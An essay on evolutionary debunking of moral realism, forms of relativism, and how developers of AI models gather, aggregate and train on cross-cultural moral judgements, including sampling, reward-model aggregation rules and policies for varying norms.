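Some realists defend the idea that evolution tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it are flawed. Others look for a different connection between evolution and truth. Skarsaune assumes in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Evolution made people enjoy nourishing food, company and their children's welfare, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them and left more offspring. People then came to judge these things good. If pleasure is usually good, those judgements are mostly true, even though natural selection did not favour people for recognising moral truths. Enoch (2010) gives a similar explanation in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, but assumes instead that survival is good.

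Street could object that evolution also gave us the belief that pleasure is good. Skarsaune answers that if this belief is false, most of our judgements about what is good are probably false too, whether or not realism is true. Realists would therefore face no special problem.

This reply supports the belief that my pain is bad for me, but not the belief that your pain gives me a reason to help you. Skarsaune accepts that evolution may have misled people about reciprocity, altruism and outsiders, but argues that its influence on these judgements is weaker, since Christian ethics, for example, rejects returning harm for harm. Christian teaching is weak evidence of what people are inclined to do. Most players in the later money games were Christian or Muslim, yet some people in every population paid to punish low offers.

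### Three claims about relativism

Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread, and matter more than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group's standards. In LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, J. David Velleman compares "wrong" to "tall", which has no universal standard. If the Kikuyu say that there is nothing wrong with female circumcision and the Mbuti say that there is, metaethical relativists hold that both may be speaking the truth, each by their own standard. The two groups would still disagree about how to treat young women.

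The duty to tolerate is the moral claim that we should not interfere with people who act on moral judgements we reject when there is no rational way to settle the disagreement. None of these claims follows from another.

| Inference | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Societies disagree, so moral truth is relative | One side may be mistaken |
| Moral truth is relative, so societies disagree | Every society could happen to have the same standards |
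| Societies disagree, so we should tolerate | A fact about disagreement does not say how to treat people who disagree |
| Moral truth is relative, so we should tolerate | The duty would hold only for groups whose standards include it |
| We should tolerate, so moral truth is relative | The duty to tolerate could itself be an objective truth |
| We should tolerate, so societies disagree | A duty can exist when there is no occasion for it, like the duty to rescue when nobody is drowning |

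The argument from moral disagreement to metaethical relativism also requires that the disagreements have no rational solution, and that relative truth explains this better than the alternatives do. One alternative is that nobody can know moral truths, and another is that there are none. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends a third, that moral judgements can be true or false without being relative even when a disagreement is deep.

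David Wong suggested connecting metaethical relativism with tolerance through the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. For example, our standards might make free speech a right, while another society's standards permit it to restrict the press for the good of the community. If relativism is true, members of that society could be rational and well informed and still have no reason to accept our interference, in which case we should not interfere. The argument gives a reason for tolerance only to people who accept the principle, which Wong took from Kant, who rejected relativism.

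Of these views, metaethical relativism comes closest to saying that agreement makes a judgement right. But relativists can hold that a majority is wrong if they tie moral truth to a society's most basic standards instead of its current opinions. American opponents of slavery before the Civil War could then have been right by values their society already held. Relativists still have to explain why those standards should bind a dissident who rejects them, especially if powerful people imposed them on everyone else. In his later work, Wong argues that a true morality must promote both cooperation and individual flourishing. Several moralities can do this while ranking shared values differently, but a code that does not is not a true morality, even if everyone in a society accepts it.

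## How to build training data from shared and varying judgements

Developers who train models on human judgements must decide whom to ask, what to ask, what to record and how to combine the answers before philosophers agree on whether those judgements are true. The early decisions limit the later ones, because no method of combining answers can recover the views of people the developers didn't ask.

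### Whom to ask

A dataset can represent a population only if its developers first specify which one. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a national average and an average for one age group are different targets, even when both come from the same survey. A sample that matches a country's population may also contain too few members of a small group. If a minority makes up 10% of a society, a random sample of 54 people will include about five of them, and roughly one such sample in twelve will include two or fewer. Developers can interview extra members of the minority, then give each of their answers less weight when estimating the national average.

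Comparing societies takes many raters. The Global Study of Everyday Norms collected about 54 ratings of each situated behaviour from a typical society. If ratings within a society have a standard deviation of 1.4 on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5, the standard error of one society's average is 1.4 ÷ √54, or 0.19. The standard error of the difference between two societies is 0.19 × √2, or 0.27. A test at the 95% level detects a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 0.53 points.

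| Raters per society | Smallest difference that passes the test |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 0.97 |
| 54 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |

Even a true difference of 0.53 would pass only about half the time with 54 raters, because chance lowers the observed difference as often as it raises it. The predicted gap between Sweden and Ethiopia, the two extremes, was about 0.9 for an average everyday act. Most societies are much closer together, so a dataset of this size cannot separate most pairs on a single act. It will also produce false differences, because about 200 of the 4,005 pairs among 90 societies would pass the test by chance even if all the societies had the same norm.

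Many AI datasets have far fewer raters, usually three to five per item according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). To study how best to allocate a fixed number of ratings, the researchers simulated comparisons between two models, one that matched the human raters and one with 30% of its answers changed at random. On D3CODE, a dataset in which people from 21 countries rated how offensive comments were, 1,000 ratings were enough to tell the models apart on measures that compare the full spread of answers, and 60 to 100 raters per comment worked best. At 100 raters per comment, 1,000 ratings cover only ten comments. That may be enough to compare two models, but a training set has to cover a much wider range of social situations.

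One way to get more from small samples is partial pooling, which moves a society's average towards the world average when few people have answered:

estimate = w × society's average + (1 − w) × world average

w = between-society variance ÷ (between-society variance + within-society variance ÷ number of raters)

If the true averages of societies have a standard deviation of 0.4, pooling preserves 82% of the observed distance from the world average for a society with 54 raters, 29% for one with five, and 8% for one with a single rater. This prevents one eccentric respondent from determining a country's estimate, but it also makes an unusual society look ordinary until enough people there have answered. Wu and Bodhwani therefore advise researchers to report the number of people behind each estimate and the assumptions used in pooling. They also recommend checking questions on which groups agree,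 because any differences in a model's answers there would be stereotypes. Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses would be worse than pooling, because the models Eriksson and colleagues tested often got the pattern of differences wrong.

### What to ask

Choices between two answers do not show whether people would accept either, so developers who need to know what people accept should also collect ratings with a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable. The rating question must specify which kind of norm it concerns. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* distinguishes what people do, what they expect of others, what they punish and what they think one should do. Appropriateness ratings measure only the last.

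It also helps to ask people separately for their own view and for the view they think is common in their society. Agarwal and colleagues asked only what was typical, reasoning that any individual may differ from the national tendency. But if 60% of people accept a practice and most of them believe their neighbours condemn it, asking only about typical views will record a norm that most people don't personally support.

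Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that automatically counting preferences about how other people live, such as beliefs about their sexuality, can restrict those people's freedom. Developers can use survey questions that separate "I would not do this" from "nobody should be free to do this". They cannot tell the two apart if they ask only whether the conduct is good.

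Asking people to choose only once also doesn't show how strongly they prefer their answer. An even split between two answers can come from indifferent people picking at random or from two groups with strong opposite preferences. If each person later answers a reworded version of the question, indifferent people will repeat their choice about half the time, while those with strong preferences nearly always will.

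*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that one comparison per person is not enough to apply rules that favour broad approval over polarised support, while two can be enough under mild conditions. The paper adds that the time people take to choose may indicate how strongly they feel, although people reading in a second language will also be slower. Raters also need answers that differ in substance, such as the deliberately varied ones that Zhang and colleagues used.

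### What to record

Each label should keep the situation, the society and the spread of answers, because averaging over any of them creates a judgement nobody made. If people rate laughing −1.5 in a library and 2.1 at a party, the average is 0.3, which wrongly suggests that laughing is mildly acceptable in both places. If one society approves of an act and another condemns it, a dataset that doesn't record the country will look like it came from one divided society. A chatbot should tell visitors to each of these societies what people there expect, and say that people disagree only when the society itself is divided.

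The spread of judgements also affects the scores that training assigns to answers. When 60% of people prefer answer x to answer y, standard training on their individual choices puts the two scores about 0.4 apart. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent developers first replace the individual choices with the majority's choice. Every recorded comparison then favours x, so training pushes the scores as far apart as the method allows.

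A language model can fail to reflect a 60–40 split even when the scores used to train it record that split accurately. During training, a setting called β controls how strongly the model shifts towards high-scoring answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(β × score). If the model was equally likely to give x or y at first, the odds become 1.5 to 1 at β = 1, which matches the population. At β = 10 they become about 58 to 1, and the model rarely gives the minority's answer. Developers who want a model to reflect disagreement therefore have to check its answers as well as its training data.

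A record should also show which answers came from the same person, using a code instead of a name. Forty ratings from one harsh judge all reflect that judge's harshness, so they shouldn't be treated as independent. Pandita and colleagues tested the effect with 350 conversations that all 123 raters had judged. At 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the simulation kept each rater's answers together and 0.019 when it did not. Ignoring which answers came from the same rater made the evidence look stronger than it was. Linking answers creates a privacy risk, though, because a long enough series can reveal a person's country and perhaps much more.

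### What pooling does to disagreement

Suppose that 60% of people rank three answers x, y, z from best to worst, and 40% rank them y, z, x. Then x wins a majority vote against both y and z, with 60% each time, and everyone prefers y to z. But if developers sample all pairs evenly, y has the highest average win rate, because it wins 40% of its comparisons with x and all of those with z.

| Answer | Majority votes won | Average win rate | Score after standard training |
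|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| y | 1 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| z | 0 | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The last column gives the scores that best fit these choices in the standard reward model, with x's score set to zero. From the gap between x and y, the model predicts that 58% of people prefer y to x, but only 40% do. This error occurs because the model gives each answer a single score to fit all its comparisons, and always being chosen over z raises y's score.

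Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but does not reach the model, such as the identity of the person choosing. With hidden context, standard training ranks answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which candidates earn points according to their place on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

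The result depends on which other answers are present. *Differential Voting* (2026) notes that when only two answers are compared, the same training method gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. Without z, then, x would score higher. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that in larger sets, an answer that beats every other one head to head can still lose overall.

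Near-copies can change the ranking too. If the dataset contains four slightly reworded versions of y, and people are evenly split among them, each version's average win rate falls to 0.58. The win rate of x stays at 0.6, so x now ranks first even though nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Someone still has to decide how to measure closeness, and communities may disagree about whether a small difference in wording, such as a short phrase about God, is trivial or the main point.

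Real reward models cannot score each answer independently. Halpern and colleagues also review a proof that this can lead to a worse failure, in which a model gives the lower score to an answer that everyone prefers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper, presents a less pessimistic view of the remedy. It cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy in which reweighting the comparisons in the training data restores both respect for unanimous preferences and consistency with majority votes.

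Raters who understand the system can also exploit it. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer z to y, the win rates become 0.6 for x, 0.4 for y and 0.5 for z, so their favourite answer, x, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way.

### Majority, worst-off group or separate answers

Whether it is a mistake for y to win depends on what the developer wants. Now suppose the 60% all live in society A and the 40% all live in society B.

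| Rule | Answer chosen | Its rank in A | Its rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head majority | x | 1st | 3rd |
| Average win rate | y | 2nd | 1st |
| Best result for the worst-off group | y | 2nd | 1st |
| Society-specific | x in A, y in B | 1st | 1st |

The majority rule gives society B its least favourite answer. Developers apply this rule, perhaps without intending to, when they replace individual choices with majority votes before training. The average win rate produces a compromise here that nobody ranks last, but it does not reliably protect minorities. If society A had 80% of the people, x would have a win rate of 0.8 and y only 0.6, so x would be chosen. In this example, that happens whenever A exceeds two thirds of the population, while the worst-off-group rule would still choose y.

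That rule has its own weakness because ranks do not show how much anyone loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes the information. If reading it lowers welfare by one unit for 80% of customers and raises it by twenty units for the other 20%, including it raises average welfare by 3.2 units, yet it loses the vote by 80 to 20. Giving more weight to strong preferences would solve this case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

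Society-specific answers look best in the table because each society gets its first choice. They are possible only when the answer can vary by audience, as with advice on table manners but not a single public statement to both societies. They also rely on everyone in A agreeing, which seldom happens in real societies.

### Five policies for training

The simplest policy is to train every model on one common standard. This works best where societies agree. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* finds that they largely agree on how to rank familiar acts by how appropriate they are. A common standard can also give people persecuted by their neighbours the same protection as everyone else. The main objection is that whoever writes the standard imposes it on people who reject it. Gabriel argues that even someone who had discovered the true morality could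 not expect to convince everyone by evidence and reasoning, so building it into a powerful technology could become a form of domination.

Gabriel instead looks for an overlapping consensus, John Rawls's term for agreement on principles among people who accept them for different reasons. Human rights are a strong candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and still others because rights have helped prevent harm. Gabriel cites justifications for them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

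This consensus on human rights has limits. Rights against violence have wide support but give no guidance on most everyday questions. Rights to goods such as health care would offer more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot. Gabriel also considers whether published codes of AI ethics could be a source of consensus. A review of 84 such documents found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreement about what they mean. Companies wrote the largest share, and few documents came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI.

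Under society-specific judgement, a model applies the norms of the society where it is used. People then live by principles they have endorsed, at least if they share the local majority's views. The policy suits etiquette, where following the local custom seldom hurts anyone. Its main problem is that an oppressive practice can also have wide local support. Gabriel thinks developers may have to build in limits for such cases, since it can't be right for whoever governs a territory to decide how AI may treat the people in it. He adds that AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide along national borders.

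Personalisation goes further and fits the model to each user. The best argument for it is that most variation in values lies within countries, so a person's choices are a better guide than their nationality to which wedding toast they would like. But norms govern how people treat one another, and a user's fondness for loud music does not make it acceptable to other passengers on a bus. Gabriel also cites Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to accept having little. A personalised model could learn low expectations from someone who has never been offered more, then give advice that confirms them.

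Training data could also preserve the distribution of views. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims that developers often confuse: covering the range of views that people hold, following a perspective that the user has specified, and matching how common each view is. If 50% of residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change, a model could describe all three positions, argue for one on request, or give each answer as often as residents hold that view. None of the 29 studies that met their strictest criteria tested whether a model covered the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

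Preserving the distribution works best when a user wants to know what people think, but it works badly as a rule for advice. If 10% of people approve of secretly reading a partner's messages, a model that matched this share would recommend it in one conversation out of ten. A close match can also hide an omission. If the true shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, a model that gives 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only ten percentage points, yet it omits the view of one person in ten.

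Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the spread of judgements in the reward model itself, by having it give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested this on data in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the two combined. The method therefore detected the disagreement without any record of which instruction each rater had followed.

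They then used the low end of each range to score answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the more cautious scoring, which was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. With cultural data, the same caution could penalise any answer that people disagree on, including a minority's legitimate view.

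Finally, developers can train a model on written principles. The public can read these, criticise them and ask for changes, which is hardly possible with millions of separate choices. Gabriel discusses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He expects they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, thinks they might want it to benefit the worst-off most, which gives some support to the worst-off-group rule.

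The main objection is that principles seldom decide particular cases. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles conflict or favour neither answer, so someone has to interpret them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges and argues that current methods give them too much discretion with too little scrutiny. Two annotators may both accept honesty and kindness as principles but disagree about whether to tell a dying man his prognosis. If all the annotators come from one society, they will settle such cases by that society's norms, even though the principles are supposed to represent everyone. Recording which principle decided each choice would at least let others see this influence.

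### Four classes of item

The evidence on human agreement suggests that no single policy suits every judgement, so developers could sort items into four classes and treat each differently. This procedure is an inference from that evidence, not an established method.

| Class | What the data look like | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared | A large majority on the same side in every society measured | One label for all societies |
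| Varying between societies | A large majority in each society, but not always on the same side | A separate label for each society |
| Disputed within societies | No large majority | The share of people behind each answer, and their reasons |
| Unmeasured | Too few answers, or none from the people concerned | No verdict until someone has asked |

An item can be settled in one society and disputed in another, so developers would have to classify it separately for each society. They would also have to decide what counts as a large majority. If the threshold were 80% and about 80% of a society's 54 raters approved, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, so developers couldn't be sure whether that society met the threshold.

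For varying items, the model must identify the relevant society, which is usually where the act takes place rather than where the user comes from. If this is unclear, its response should include a clarifying question or a statement that customs differ. For disputed items, the model can describe the main positions without presenting one as the national view. For unmeasured items, its response should express uncertainty, and developers should first collect answers for the items where a wrong guess would do the most damage.

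Suppose 85% of people in one society and 15% in another think it appropriate to kiss a stranger on the cheek when introduced. If a dataset pools equal numbers of people from both without recording their society, it will show 50% approval, and the custom will look disputed everywhere. If the dataset records each person's society, it will show the difference, and the model can tell a traveller what to expect. The label also has to specify the situation, since the same people may reject the kiss at a job interview. When people from both societies meet, the worst-off-group rule would recommend a greeting that nobody minds, even if few people like it best.

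Accidental injury is harder to classify because it raises several questions. Most societies studied judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm, so that comparison could reasonably go in the widely shared class. How far an accident excuses someone varies more, but the study of ten societies had so few raters in each that many apparent differences and similarities between particular societies belong in the unmeasured class. A developer would also need separate items on blame, punishment, compensation and whether relatives share responsibility. If a single question asked whether the man "should pay", two societies could appear to disagree because one took it to mean a fine and the other the cost of a doctor.

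The procedure fails on a norm that harms a minority, because it trains models to follow majority approval, which doesn't prove that a norm is right. Suppose a custom bars a minority from the village well. The minority is 10% of the population and all of them reject the custom, but 95% of everyone else approves. Overall approval is about 86%, which passes the 80% threshold. If other societies had similar customs and majorities, the procedure would classify the exclusion as widely shared and train every model to accept it.

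Before sorting an item, developers should therefore also compare the answers of people the norm burdens with those of everyone else. In this case, 0% of the people it burdens approve, compared with 95% of the others. A model could still accurately report that most villagers support the custom and that the people it excludes reject it. But if a user asks whether to turn someone away from the well, the model should not treat the majority's approval as permission. A principle that protects access to water would give it a reason to advise against turning the person away.

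The check cannot replace moral judgement. Smokers may reject a restaurant smoking ban as firmly as the minority rejects exclusion from the well, so the survey results could look the same. To treat the two cases differently, someone has to decide that losing access to water is a serious harm and that waiting to smoke is not.
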